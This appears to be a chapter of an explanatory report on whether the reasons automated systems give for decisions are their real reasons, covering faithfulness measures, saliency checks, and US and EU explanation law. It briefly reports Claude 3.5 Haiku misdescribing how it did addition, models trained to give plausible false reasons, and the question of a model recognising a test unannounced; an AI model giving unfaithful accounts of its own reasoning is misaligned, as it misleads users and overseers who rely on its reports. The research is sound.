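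When a system is asked whether a change would have affected its decision, its answer is a prediction that may be wrong, so it is better to make the change and run the model again where possible. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to answer such questions about their own behaviour, and trained each on the same information about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own, so they found no sign that a model has special access to its own reasons. Mayne and colleagues, however, found a small advantage for a model's own explanations. The studies used different models and tasks, so both results may be right.

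### Testing a claimed objective with outcomes

Data on what later happened to people can narrow the possibilities for a model's objective, which changing its inputs cannot reveal. The test, used by Obermeyer and colleagues, is to check whether people with equal scores have about the same amount of the claimed quantity on average, whichever group they belong to. If the score measures something else, that quantity should match more closely across groups.

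Patient A is sicker than patient B but has lower expected spending, so B's higher rank matches expected spending rather than illness. One pair is weak evidence, though, because even a model trained to predict illness would put some pairs in the wrong order. So the hospital looks at several hundred patients with the same score, say 60 out of 100, and divides them into those who live near a clinic, like B, and those who live far from one, like A.

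| Patients with a score of 60 | Average chronic conditions | Average spending in the following year |
|---|---|---|
| Live near a clinic | 3.0 | $6,900 |
| Live far from a clinic | 4.2 | $7,000 |

The two groups differ a good deal in illness but hardly at all in spending. If the pattern repeats at other scores, spending describes what the score measures much better than illness does.

The gap in illness refutes the claim that equal scores mean equal illness, which is usually the claim staff rely on. The gap alone would not show that the developer had trained the model on something other than illness, because a model trained to predict illness may do it badly for people who live far from a clinic. The close match with spending makes spending a likely objective, though not the only possible one.

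The test also needs a good measure of the criterion the vendor claims. Counting only diagnoses would hide part of the gap if the distant patients rarely see a doctor, so it helps to have blood tests too. The decision can also change the outcome. If the programme's nurses keep patients out of hospital, the selected patients will appear to have needed less help. Lenders face a greater difficulty, because nobody finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid the loan.

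Auditors often can't get suitable data. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits of two models, one predicting new offences and the other health insurance coverage. They compared what an auditor could learn from summary statistics and from individual records with or without the model's outputs. Even though the audits only compared results between groups, common ways of protecting privacy, such as removing details from the records or anonymising them, could greatly increase auditors' errors when they used individual records.

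Zaccour and colleagues also warn that artificial records made to resemble real ones may leave out unusual people. That would especially weaken a test of objectives, because illness and spending go together for most patients, so the evidence comes mainly from unusual ones like A.

### Retraining the model or changing its internal states

A developer can train a new model without a feature and compare it with the original. This avoids the problem of impossible applicants, because the new model does not use that feature as an input. Shanklin and colleagues distinguish this method, which changes the model itself, from tests that only change inputs.

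The results of retraining are easy to misread, however. Suppose the bank in the company town has a model that uses only years at the current address, and it trains a new one without that feature. The new model relies on years in the job and makes the same decisions. The bank might conclude that years at the address never mattered, when they had determined every decision the old model made. Retraining shows whether other features can replace the missing one. That is useful to a bank that wants to stop using addresses, but it doesn't show why last year's applicants were refused. Retraining on a different target can reveal more, as it did in Obermeyer and colleagues' experiment.

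With full access, a tester can also look for the stated criterion among the model's internal signals. Karvonen and colleagues tried three tools that translate these signals into readable descriptions. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, read a response and predicted whether a particular edit to the prompt would change the behaviour being tested. It could use a tool up to five times before answering. Its predictions were no better with any of the tools than with the response alone, and the tools didn't improve the predictions of GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either.

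The tools' descriptions usually included both the feature and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. One tool's output included the causal link for only 0.6 per cent of the claims where the edit changed the behaviour. A description may mention a wrong range and the names "max" and "min" without mentioning that the names caused the error.

The researchers barred the predictor from changing the prompt or the model's internal signals, since that would have let it run the experiment instead of predicting the result. Changing internal signals can give direct evidence about causes, as it did when Anthropic's researchers studied the cosine problem.

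Karvonen and colleagues could check the tools only on questions that editing the prompt could also answer, so the tools weren't needed there. They matter more when no such edit exists, for example when developers want to know whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test without saying so in its output. The tools' failure on the easier questions is a reason to be cautious about their results on the harder ones.

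### Who can run which check?

| Who is checking | What they usually have | What they can test | What they usually can't test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person affected | The letter and their own data | Whether the reason is true of them and implies anything specific | Whether it influenced the decision |
| An outside auditor with queries | Inputs and outputs | Whether changing a feature changes the decision | The training target and how staff use the score |
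| A regulator with records | Documents, data and the power to demand tests | The target, the threshold, outcomes and how the company chose its reasons | Anything the company never recorded |
| The developer | The model, training data and code | Features, targets and internal signals | How customers use the score, unless they report it |

People can sometimes test more by pooling their data than the first row suggests. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025) describes an audit of Uber's pay that used data, including detailed trip records, that drivers had obtained from the company through legal requests. The audit found that after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, passengers paid more but drivers were no better off. Records like these can test a company's claims about pay, but they can't show which criteria the software used to set a particular fare.

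In *Why am I seeing this* (2024), 15 participants experimented with software that created imaginary users with different characteristics. They could change a characteristic and see how the advertisements changed. A mortgage applicant has no comparable way to test her lender's model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because it gives them concrete evidence about the system they are auditing. Casper and colleagues argue that such access isn't enough for a rigorous audit. Both claims seem right. Queries could show that the lender's letters were wrong about 140 people, but not what the lender had trained its model to predict. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had. This is sensible, because "we found no sign that the model uses postcodes" is a much weaker finding after a few hundred queries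 than after reading the code.

Regulators can demand records that outsiders never see. In 2025 the student loan company Earnest reached a settlement with the Massachusetts Attorney General and agreed to stop using a rule based on immigration status and a variable called "Cohort Default Rate". According to the National Law Review, the variable measured loan defaults at particular colleges, and Earnest's denial notices allegedly failed to give the real basis for refusals because of limitations in its system's design. An applicant would have had little reason to suspect that other students' defaults had counted against her. Earnest paid 2.5 million dollars but denies the allegations (ABA Banking Journal, 2025), and the settlement doesn't establish that the notices were false.

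Developers and lenders are in the best position to test their own explanations, but they don't always do it. CFPB examiners who visited car lenders with complex scoring models found that the lenders had not checked whether their method of selecting reasons for refusal letters was accurate, so they did not know whether the reasons they sent were right. The examiners told the lenders to test the method. By January 2025 the lenders had submitted reports on their efforts, and the examiners were still reviewing them.

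## Do the measures of faithfulness agree?

To test its method of selecting reasons, as the CFPB's examiners demanded, a lender needs a way to score the faithfulness of explanations. Researchers have proposed many measures, but two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. The choice of measure therefore sometimes determines which explanation counts as more faithful.

### Three common measures

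Each measure below compares a model's output for the original input with its output for an altered one. Let f(x) be the model's score for the original input x, such as the probability it gives to its chosen answer.

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed infidelity, which applies to explanations that give each feature a number:

infidelity = the average over changes I of (I·Φ − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

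Φ is the explanation's list of numbers, and I is a change a tester makes to the input. I·Φ is the drop in score the explanation predicts for this change, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual drop. If the tester deletes words from a text, the predicted drop is the sum of those words' numbers. Infidelity is the average squared error of the predictions, so 0 is perfect.

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations that select words or passages from a text. If R is the selection,

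sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

Sufficiency is how far the score falls when only the selected words remain. A small drop is better, because it means those words are enough to support the answer. Comprehensiveness is how far the score falls when the tester deletes the selected words. A large drop is better, because it means the model needed them.

### How the measures can disagree

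Suppose a program estimates the probability that a film review is favourable. A tester gives it the words "not only good" and then several shorter versions.

| Words the program receives | Score |
|---|---|
| not only good | 0.9 |
| good | 0.9 |
| not only | 0.9 |
| only | 0.3 |
| not good | 0.4 |

"Not only" scores well by itself, perhaps because it usually introduces praise in the training reviews.

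One explanation cites the word "good". That word alone scores 0.9, so the explanation's sufficiency is 0, which is perfect. But deleting "good" leaves "not only", which also scores 0.9, so its comprehensiveness is 0 too, the same as for a word that had no effect. Another explanation cites "only". Its sufficiency is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and its comprehensiveness is 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The explanation that cites "good" is therefore better by sufficiency but worse by comprehensiveness.

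Both results are calculated correctly. "Good" is enough for a high score, but the score stays high without it if "not only" is there. "Only" is not enough for a high score, but deleting it turns the phrase into "not good". The strict lender described earlier raises the same difficulty. Either fault was enough for a refusal, so correcting just one did not help applicants who had both.

Infidelity scores depend on which changes the tester makes to the input, so they don't establish which explanation is more faithful. For example, one explanation might give 0.5 to "good" and the other 0.5 to "only", with both giving 0 to the remaining words.

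| Words the tester deletes | Actual drop | Drop predicted by the "good" explanation | Drop predicted by the "only" explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| not, only | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| not, good | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 |

The ranking of "good" and "only" reverses when the tester deletes two words at a time instead of one, even though the formula for infidelity is the same. Deleting one word at a time, as in the top two rows, gives an infidelity of 0.25 for "good" and 0 for "only", while deleting two, as in the bottom two rows, gives 0.005 for "good" and 0.305 for "only".

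Yeh and colleagues show that several popular explanation methods are each the best possible for some choice of changes to the input. The gradient, which is how steeply the output responds to each feature, is best for tiny changes to one feature at a time. Methods that delete features singly are best when the changes set one feature at a time to zero, and Shapley values are best for a certain weighting of all the possible combinations of features. The choice of changes may therefore determine which method scores best.

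Shanklin and colleagues show that such conflicts can occur even when adding a feature never lowers the score, unlike in odd phrases such as "not only good", where adding a word can lower it. They built a model of this kind with four features and a score from 0 to 20. They then compared three explanations of the same output, using each explanation's two highest-rated features to calculate sufficiency and comprehensiveness.

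| Numbers given to the four features | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each measure ranks a different explanation first.

The measures conflict less on real data. DeYoung and colleagues scored explanations based on attention weights, gradients and LIME on seven datasets, including film reviews, claims to fact-check and reports of medical trials. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness ranked attention and gradients in opposite order on five of the seven datasets, but the differences in sufficiency were tiny, at most 0.015. LIME scored best on both measures on six datasets. So the measures may often agree when one method is clearly better, and conflict mainly when two are close.

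The same results show why agreement with people is a poor substitute for either measure. On five of the seven datasets, attention weights matched the passages that people had marked as evidence better than LIME did. But on all seven, deleting the words that LIME rated highest reduced the model's confidence more than deleting the words with the highest attention weights.

### Does disagreement mean that a measure is wrong?

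If two thermometers in the same room show different temperatures, at least one is inaccurate. Shanklin and colleagues argue that measures of faithfulness are usually not like this, because they define different quantities. To show where the definitions differ, they write each measure in the form

faithfulness = A over comparisons ω drawn from ν of [ℓ(ω)]

Here ν determines which altered inputs the tester compares with the original, ℓ determines what counts as a good result in each comparison, and A combines the results into one number, usually by averaging. They rewrote eight published measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations. Comprehensiveness, for example, compares the original only with the text minus the selected words, and counts a large drop in score as good. Infidelity uses many comparisons and counts a small prediction error as good.

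Requiring an explanation to be accurate does not settle these choices, because highlighting a word such as "good" could mean that the word was enough for the program to give its answer or that the program needed it. Shanklin and colleagues think that how the explanation is used must justify the choice, including what it is meant to explain, what rules apply to it and what purpose it serves. They apply this to the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants.

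The approach seems right for many practical questions. A borrower who finds an error in her file wants to know whether correcting it would have changed the decision, which is close to what comprehensiveness measures. An auditor who suspects that living in a certain postcode is enough to get people refused should use a measure closer to sufficiency.

Other researchers are more pessimistic. Shanklin and colleagues quote Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2025), who concluded that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". They also cite Azzolin and colleagues, who questioned whether faithfulness is a sensible goal for graph neural networks, which process data about connected things. Tomsett and colleagues (2020) applied reliability tests from psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, and found that measures for image explanations did not all measure the same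 notion of fidelity. Barr and colleagues (2023) also found that measures disagreed.

Measures may disagree because they are unreliable or because they measure different quantities. There is stronger evidence of unreliability when a single measure's ranking changes because of a detail that should not matter, such as the colour a tester uses to cover part of a photograph. A good reason for choosing comprehensiveness does not make its result reliable if that result depends on the colour. Shanklin and colleagues treat reliability as a separate question from whether a measure suits its purpose, and a measure could be both unreliable and unsuitable. Sun concludes that no single measure is enough for all tasks and applications.

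Because their approach lets a company choose a measure to suit the use, the company could calculate several and then find a justification for the one that makes its explanations look most faithful. It would be safer to make the company choose a measure, and publish its reasons, before it runs the tests.

The framework is also limited because it considers only the model's outputs. Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have carried the 1, a method that always gives the right sum, so comparing outputs could not have exposed the claim as false when the model added correctly. Shanklin and colleagues acknowledge that someone might instead require an explanation to match the internal calculation. Testing accuracy by that standard requires access to the model's internals.

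### Can a false reason hide beside a true one?

Disagreement among the measures matters less when an explanation cites only a criterion that the model ignored. Suppose a hospital's model receives a patient's bills, visits and diabetes status, but training has given diabetes no weight. Her score is 0.8, but it would be 0.2 without the bills, 0.7 with only the bills, and 0.1 with only her diabetes status.

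| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Bills | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Diabetes | 0.7 | 0 |
| Bills and diabetes | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Both measures give a bad score to an explanation that cites only diabetes. But they give "bills and diabetes" the same score as "bills", because keeping or deleting an ignored feature does not change the system's output. A letter could therefore cite any number of unused criteria alongside one real one without lowering its score. The bail explanation that cited race and jail terms mixed true and false reasons in this way.

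Infidelity can detect a cited feature that the system never used. If the explanation gives diabetes a weight of 0.3 and a tester deletes only the diabetes, the explanation predicts that the output will drop by 0.3, but the output doesn't change. For explanations without numbers, testers could delete each cited feature separately, or prefer the shortest explanation among those with equal scores. Both precautions can fail because a feature may matter only in combination with another.

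### The trouble with deleting features

The comprehensiveness of "good" is measured by deleting the word and seeing how much the program's score changes. The deletion leaves a review that ends with "not only", which reviewers don't write, so the result depends on how the program scores an unrealistic input. Such an input is as unrealistic as a 21-year-old with ten years of credit history.

Images have the same problem. If a tester covers part of a photograph with a grey square, the score may fall because of the square rather than what it hides. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by filling the gaps with a blurred copy of the picture. Deleting too little can also mislead. Yeh and colleagues point out that removing scattered pixels loses very little information, because the neighbouring pixels show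 almost the same thing, so they suggest removing whole squares.

Hooker and colleagues proposed deleting the pixels an explanation ranks highest from the training images, then training new classifiers on the altered images so that the gaps are no longer unfamiliar to them. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes this procedure. If the explanation found the important parts, the new classifiers should do much worse.

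Retraining solves that problem, but the new classifiers are not the model that needs explaining. A retrained model may make the same decisions using a different feature, as in the example of the bank in the company town, and the test would then count against a true explanation.

### What if the explanation stays the same when the model changes?

Researchers can also alter the model instead of the input. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to test saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. Replacing a classifier's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, with random numbers erases what it learned, so a map of what it learned to look for should change too.

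They randomised the weights of Inception v3, a network that recognises objects in photographs, in 17 stages. They worked back from the layers nearest the output to those nearest the image, drawing new maps as they went. Maps made from plain gradients and from a method called GradCAM changed. But maps from Guided Backpropagation, which calculates gradients but discards negative values along the way, barely changed even when all the weights were random.

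Those maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, which finds outlines in pictures without using a trained model. This helps explain why the maps were convincing. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible reason for the answer "bird", even if an edge detector drew it.

In another check, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so the classifier could only memorise which label went with which image. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, although the labels no longer had anything to do with the digits' shapes. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) applied randomisation checks to eight methods. Every method that left the gradient calculation unmodified produced different explanations when the model's weights were randomised.

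Later work has shown that passing these checks is weak evidence of faithfulness. Binder and colleagues proved that maps of random noise score very well, because two such maps hardly resemble each other. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) found that existing methods could pass after a small modification, and called for subtler checks. Researchers still use the original checks. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), a new method's maps changed after randomisation, which the paper takes as a sign that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That conclusion is too strong, because the maps could depend on the weights and still highlight the wrong regions.

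Failing the checks may not be conclusive either. When Binder and colleagues covered the regions that each map ranked highest and measured how much the model's score fell, Guided Backpropagation did much better than plain gradients. They also argue that even a faithful map should partly survive randomisation. If the layers nearest the image don't respond to a lake in the background, the later layers can't use it, so the lake should stay blank in every map however the later layers are randomised. This is a good reason not to rank methods by how much their maps change, but it doesn't explain why Guided Backpropagation's maps barely changed when every layer was random.

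Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, offer an explanation that also covers this case. A standard image of a handwritten digit contains nothing to highlight except the digit. A trained network and a random one might both respond to it, so two similar maps could both be right. To test whether a method's maps depend on the model, researchers need images that contain both something a trained network should use and something it should not.

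### Tests with a known right answer

Yona and Greenfeld built such images by adding a rectangle or a circle to some of the handwritten digits. They trained one model to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape, and both reached 99 per cent accuracy. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the digit for the digit model and the shape for the shape model. In another test, they joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a model to name only the object from the group that included espresso. The maps highlighted the espresso but not the baboon, whereas an edge detector would have outlined both.

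These results suggest that Guided Backpropagation does respond to the model, at least on these tasks. The evidence consists mostly of example maps, and the study covers only two methods. Yona and Greenfeld agree with Adebayo and colleagues that nobody should use a method whose explanations don't depend on the model, but they dispute whether the 2018 experiments showed that Guided Backpropagation is such a method.

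When researchers train a model to use a known criterion, they can check an explanation against that criterion directly instead of choosing between sufficiency and comprehensiveness. But they have to make sure that the model learned what they intended. The model for paired photographs was right about only 77 per cent of new pairs, so it may sometimes have relied on something other than the intended object. This is less of a concern in *Pando*, because its models reliably applied the rules the researchers taught them.

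Researchers can also use known answers to test the measures themselves. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Chan and colleagues (2022) compared measures by how often they ranked faithful explanations above random ones. That is a useful minimum, but harmful false explanations are seldom random. A harder test would check whether a measure ranks a true reason above a plausible false one, such as those some models in *Pando* learned to give.

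It is uncertain how far results from designed tasks carry over to ordinary models. A designed task can put an espresso and a baboon in separate halves of a picture, but income, rent and postcode overlap in a loan application, and an ordinary model may use a little of each. The best method in *Pando* already had trouble when a rule combined four fields. Failure on a designed task is more informative than success, because a method that cannot tell an espresso from a baboon is unlikely to work on X-rays, while one that can may still fail to detect that a model is estimating a patient's age from her bones.

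## Does the law require the stated reasons to be the real ones?

Since the 1970s, US credit law has required the stated reasons to be the real ones. European law gives people a wider right to an explanation but is less precise about what makes one accurate. In both places, the company that made the decision also chooses how to explain it, and a person who gets a false explanation has little chance of finding out.

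### What US lenders must tell the people they turn down

Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976 to make lenders give reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B contains the detailed rules, and the CFPB's official interpretation of those on notices, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a scoring system led to the refusal, the lender may cite only factors that the system scored and must include every factor that was a principal reason.

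These rules require the stated reasons to be faithful, even when they seem implausible. If the age of an applicant's car counted against him, the lender must say so, even if he can't see what his car has to do with repaying a loan. A lender that wrote "insufficient income" instead, because it sounds more sensible, would break the rules.

The interpretation also covers decisions with more than one stage. If an applicant fails the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score. If she passes it and a loan officer then refuses her, they must come from what the officer reviewed. If her score is neither a clear pass nor a clear fail and an officer makes the decision, they must come from both the score and the officer's review. This rule governs the explanation in the letter, whereas the state laws on coverage denials mostly restrict who may refuse care.

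A separate law requires a lender to tell the applicant which key factors lowered any credit score it used. Forwarding that list does not satisfy Regulation B, because those factors may not be the reasons the lender refused the loan.

The duty is much better at preventing lenders from citing false factors, however, than at making them reveal what their models predict. A lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against someone, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It also need not say what its model predicts. Suppose a credit card company trains a model to predict how much profit each customer will bring, and the model gives a low score to a woman who always pays her balance in full and so never owes interest. A notice that cited "payment history" would name a factor the model had scored, but she would probably conclude that the company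 thought she paid late. Her score was actually low because she paid in full.

### Do the rules still apply to complex models?

When lenders used simple scorecards, staff could read the reasons for a refusal off the card. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concludes that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately. On this view, a lender can't lawfully use a model to refuse people if it can't work out the reasons for the refusals.

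Regulation B comes with sample forms that list common reasons for refusal. In a second circular, issued in 2023, the CFPB warned lenders not to tick the nearest reason on the list if it was not the real one. It said the notices help prevent and expose discrimination, because lenders have to account for their decisions, and show applicants how to improve their credit or correct a lender's mistakes.

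The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), the withdrawal is not necessarily final. The CFPB (2025) complained generally that much of its past guidance was inconsistent with the statutes, but it made no specific finding about these two circulars. Shanklin and colleagues point out that neither the statute nor the official interpretation changed. Lenders can no longer find a current CFPB document stating that complexity is no excuse, but the rules contain no exception for complex models.

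In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the main amendments removed the "effects test", narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. The amendments kept the duty to give reasons, and the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that strongly opposes them, lists adverse action notices among the unchanged parts in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*.

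Even so, the loss of the effects test makes it more important that notices be true. Under that test, a lender's use of postcodes could be unlawful, whatever the lender intended, if it disadvantaged Black applicants and the lender had no adequate business reason for it. Under the amended regulation, an applicant has to show intent, for example that the lender chose postcodes as a stand-in for race. She has little basis for doing so if her notice doesn't mention postcodes. Housing law and some state laws still allow claims based on effects.

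The amendments took effect on 21 July 2026, and two lawsuits seek to overturn them. The parties in the first will be filing arguments until January 2027 (Mondaq, *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward*). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed the second in October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Neither lawsuit challenges the rules on notices, which the amendments did not change.

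### Which reasons are the principal ones?

A lender that wants to obey Regulation B must still decide which factors mattered most. The official interpretation gives two acceptable methods. The lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people at or just above the pass mark, or those on which she scored furthest below all applicants. The two can give different answers, as with this hypothetical scorecard:

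| Factor | Applicant's points | Average just above the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 10 | 22 | 25 |
| Share of available credit in use | 12 | 20 | 30 |
| Time in current job | 20 | 23 | 25 |

The applicant's largest shortfall is in credit history (12 points) when she is compared with people who barely passed, but in credit use (18 points) when she is compared with everyone. A lender that gives one reason could therefore lawfully give either, and the system scored both.

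Shanklin and colleagues favour comparing the applicant with people near the pass mark. A notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused her application instead of approving it, and to show her where she fell short. Comparing her with people far above the mark may direct her to an improvement she doesn't need.

Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing which reasons to state. The bank later applied for a patent on it, but that doesn't show that the bank uses it. The procedure first groups related features into factors, so that several measures of credit history count as one. It then compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and uses Shapley values to divide the difference between their scores among the factors. The factors with the largest shares become the stated reasons. A lender could choose a reference profile close to the pass mark, but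 the researchers' illustration used one with favourable values on every feature.

The score in this procedure is the log-odds of default,

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the estimated probability that the applicant will default. In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, four things count against an applicant. A short credit history and high utilisation raise her log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments raise them by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, whatever else is in her file.

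Whichever of history and utilisation is added second gets the whole 4, so each has a Shapley value of 2. Late payments have a value of 3 and inquiries 2.5. A notice that gives two reasons will therefore cite late payments and inquiries.

Suppose the applicant's log-odds of default are 1.5 and the lender refuses anyone above −2, which is about a 12 per cent chance.

| What she corrects | Log-odds | Chance of default | Decision |
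|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 82% | Refused |
| Credit history alone | −2.5 | 8% | Approved |
| Utilisation alone | −2.5 | 8% | Approved |
| Late payments alone | −1.5 | 18% | Refused |
| Inquiries alone | −1.0 | 27% | Refused |
| Late payments and inquiries | −4.0 | 2% | Approved |

The notice is of some use, because she will get the loan if she deals with both reasons it gives. But lowering her utilisation would have been enough on its own, and the notice doesn't mention utilisation. If the credit bureau got her utilisation figure wrong, she has no reason to check it.

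Whether the notice is lawful depends on what "principal" means. The principal reasons could be the factors with the largest shares of the score, which are late payments and inquiries, or the factors that would make the most difference if corrected, which are history and utilisation. The official interpretation doesn't specify which. Its two methods rely on every factor having its own points, as on a scorecard, but here utilisation is worth either 4 points or none, depending on the applicant's history.

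Shanklin and colleagues do not recommend requiring lenders to cite whichever single correction helps most, because that rule fails with the strict lender described earlier. Correcting only one of the applicant's two faults changes nothing, so neither would count as a reason. In their own example, the lender could avoid the problem by listing all four factors. Regulation B sets no maximum number of reasons, though the official interpretation advises that more than four are unlikely to help. A lender whose model has dozens of interacting factors would still have to choose which ones to list.

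### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, covers decisions beyond lending. When a company makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means, Article 15 entitles that person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant the company had to explain the individual decision or only describe the system in general terms.

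The Court of Justice of the European Union largely settled the argument in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing about 10 euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. She asked the agency how it had reached that result. An Austrian court ruled that the agency had not told her enough, but the authorities in Vienna declined to enforce the ruling, and the dispute went to the Court of Justice.

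The Court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complicated formula would not be enough. The word "actually" makes this requirement similar to the American rule. Citing criteria that the agency could have applied, or that would have justified the same result, does not meet the standard.

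The Court also suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. In the credit example, the applicant would then learn that lower utilisation would have got her the loan, which the two-reason notice leaves out. But a company can usually choose among many such changes, and it could truthfully mention only that fewer late payments and fewer inquiries together would have got her the loan.

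Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company making this claim must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. This matters for enforcement because the authority or court can examine the method even if the applicant never does.

A company might try to avoid Article 15 by having an employee approve each decision. The Court partly prevented this in 2023, when it ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies on the score heavily. A decision probably still falls outside the rule if an employee really does make it independently, using the score as one piece of information among several.

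Article 86 of the EU's AI Act should cover more of these cases, because it requires only that the decision be based on an AI system's output. It applies to systems that the Act classes as high-risk because of their use, including most credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. A person seriously harmed by such a decision can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

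Article 86's words about the system's role are useful because the cited criterion is sometimes missing from the rule for using the system rather than from the model. If a European insurer used software to decide when a doctor should review a patient's file, an account of the doctor's medical reasons would probably not satisfy Article 86 unless the insurer also explained what the software did. Unlike Regulation B, however, Article 86 doesn't expressly require the explanation to be accurate. A court would surely hold that a false explanation is not meaningful, but it might have more difficulty with one that is merely selective.

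It is unclear when people can start to use this right. The AI Act originally set the date as 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review, a later law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so an applicant could argue that it already applies. A lender could reply that the rules defining high-risk systems are in the same chapter as the postponed duties, so the right does not yet apply to anything. Until a court or the legislature settles this, it would be unwise to rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

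### Can a company choose the explanation that suits it?

A lender explaining a refusal to someone who may sue has interests other than giving a true explanation, unlike a developer looking for a fault in her own model. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), which Shanklin and colleagues cite, Bordt, Finck and colleagues argue that most situations in which the law demands an explanation are like the lender's. Post-hoc methods depend on choices such as the reference profile, and usually no single set of choices is correct. A company can therefore pick the explanation that serves it best, and the recipient will find it hard to prove that another would have been better. They conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for achieving the transparency that such laws are meant to provide.

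That conclusion is right about notices like the one that omits utilisation, because the lender can defend its method and the applicant can't show that the law required a different one. But it seems too strong in general, since several explanations may be defensible without every explanation being defensible. A letter that cites a feature the model never received is false whichever explanation method the lender uses, and a regulator with the list of features can prove it.

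The person who receives the letter usually can't tell whether the stated reasons are the real ones. In *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem* (2020), Le Merrer and Trédan give the example of a nightclub bouncer who turns a man away because of his race but tells him it is because of his shoes. The man can't refute this, since a club with a strict dress code and no prejudice would also have turned him away. The paper proved that the same holds for a remote computer service. A single decision and a single explanation can always be made to agree, so they cannot show that the explanation is true.

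Two explanations can contradict each other. If a bouncer turns a man away because of his shoes, then lets in someone wearing the same shoes, the first man can tell that the reason was false. Le Merrer and Trédan found that a user who compares several explanations is still unlikely to notice the deceit in practice. One difficulty is that contradictions may be rare, in which case comparing many people's explanations helps a great deal. Suppose one in every thousand pairs of applicants would reveal a contradiction. Ten applicants who share their explanations form 45 pairs, so they will probably find none. A hundred applicants form 4,950 pairs and can expect to find about five.

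### How many decisions could a company defend?

Zhou and Joachims (2023), in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision*, measured how often someone could defend a decision with reasons that played no part in it. Using the Florida records from ProPublica's study of COMPAS, a tool for predicting new arrests, they looked for justifications that cited at most three facts from a defendant's criminal record or current charge and did not mention race, sex or age. Each justification had to state, correctly, that past defendants with the same facts had been rearrested significantly more or less often than defendants in general.

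They tested this on four ways of classifying 1,235 defendants as high-risk or low-risk: COMPAS itself, a method that used only race, one that always correctly predicted who would be rearrested, and one that was random.

| How defendants were classed | Decisions with a usable justification |
|---|---|
| By COMPAS | 91.6% |
| By race alone | 88.3% |
| With perfect foresight | 91.7% |
| At random | 83.5% |

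A defendant whom the second system had classed as high-risk because of his race could nearly always have received a respectable reason that was accurate about past defendants. For 69 per cent of defendants, a justification existed for either decision, because most people's records contain some support for both, such as a serious charge and no earlier convictions. Many of the comparisons were also weaker than they looked. When someone can choose from a large number of comparisons, a few will appear statistically significant by chance, and the defendant doesn't know how many were available.

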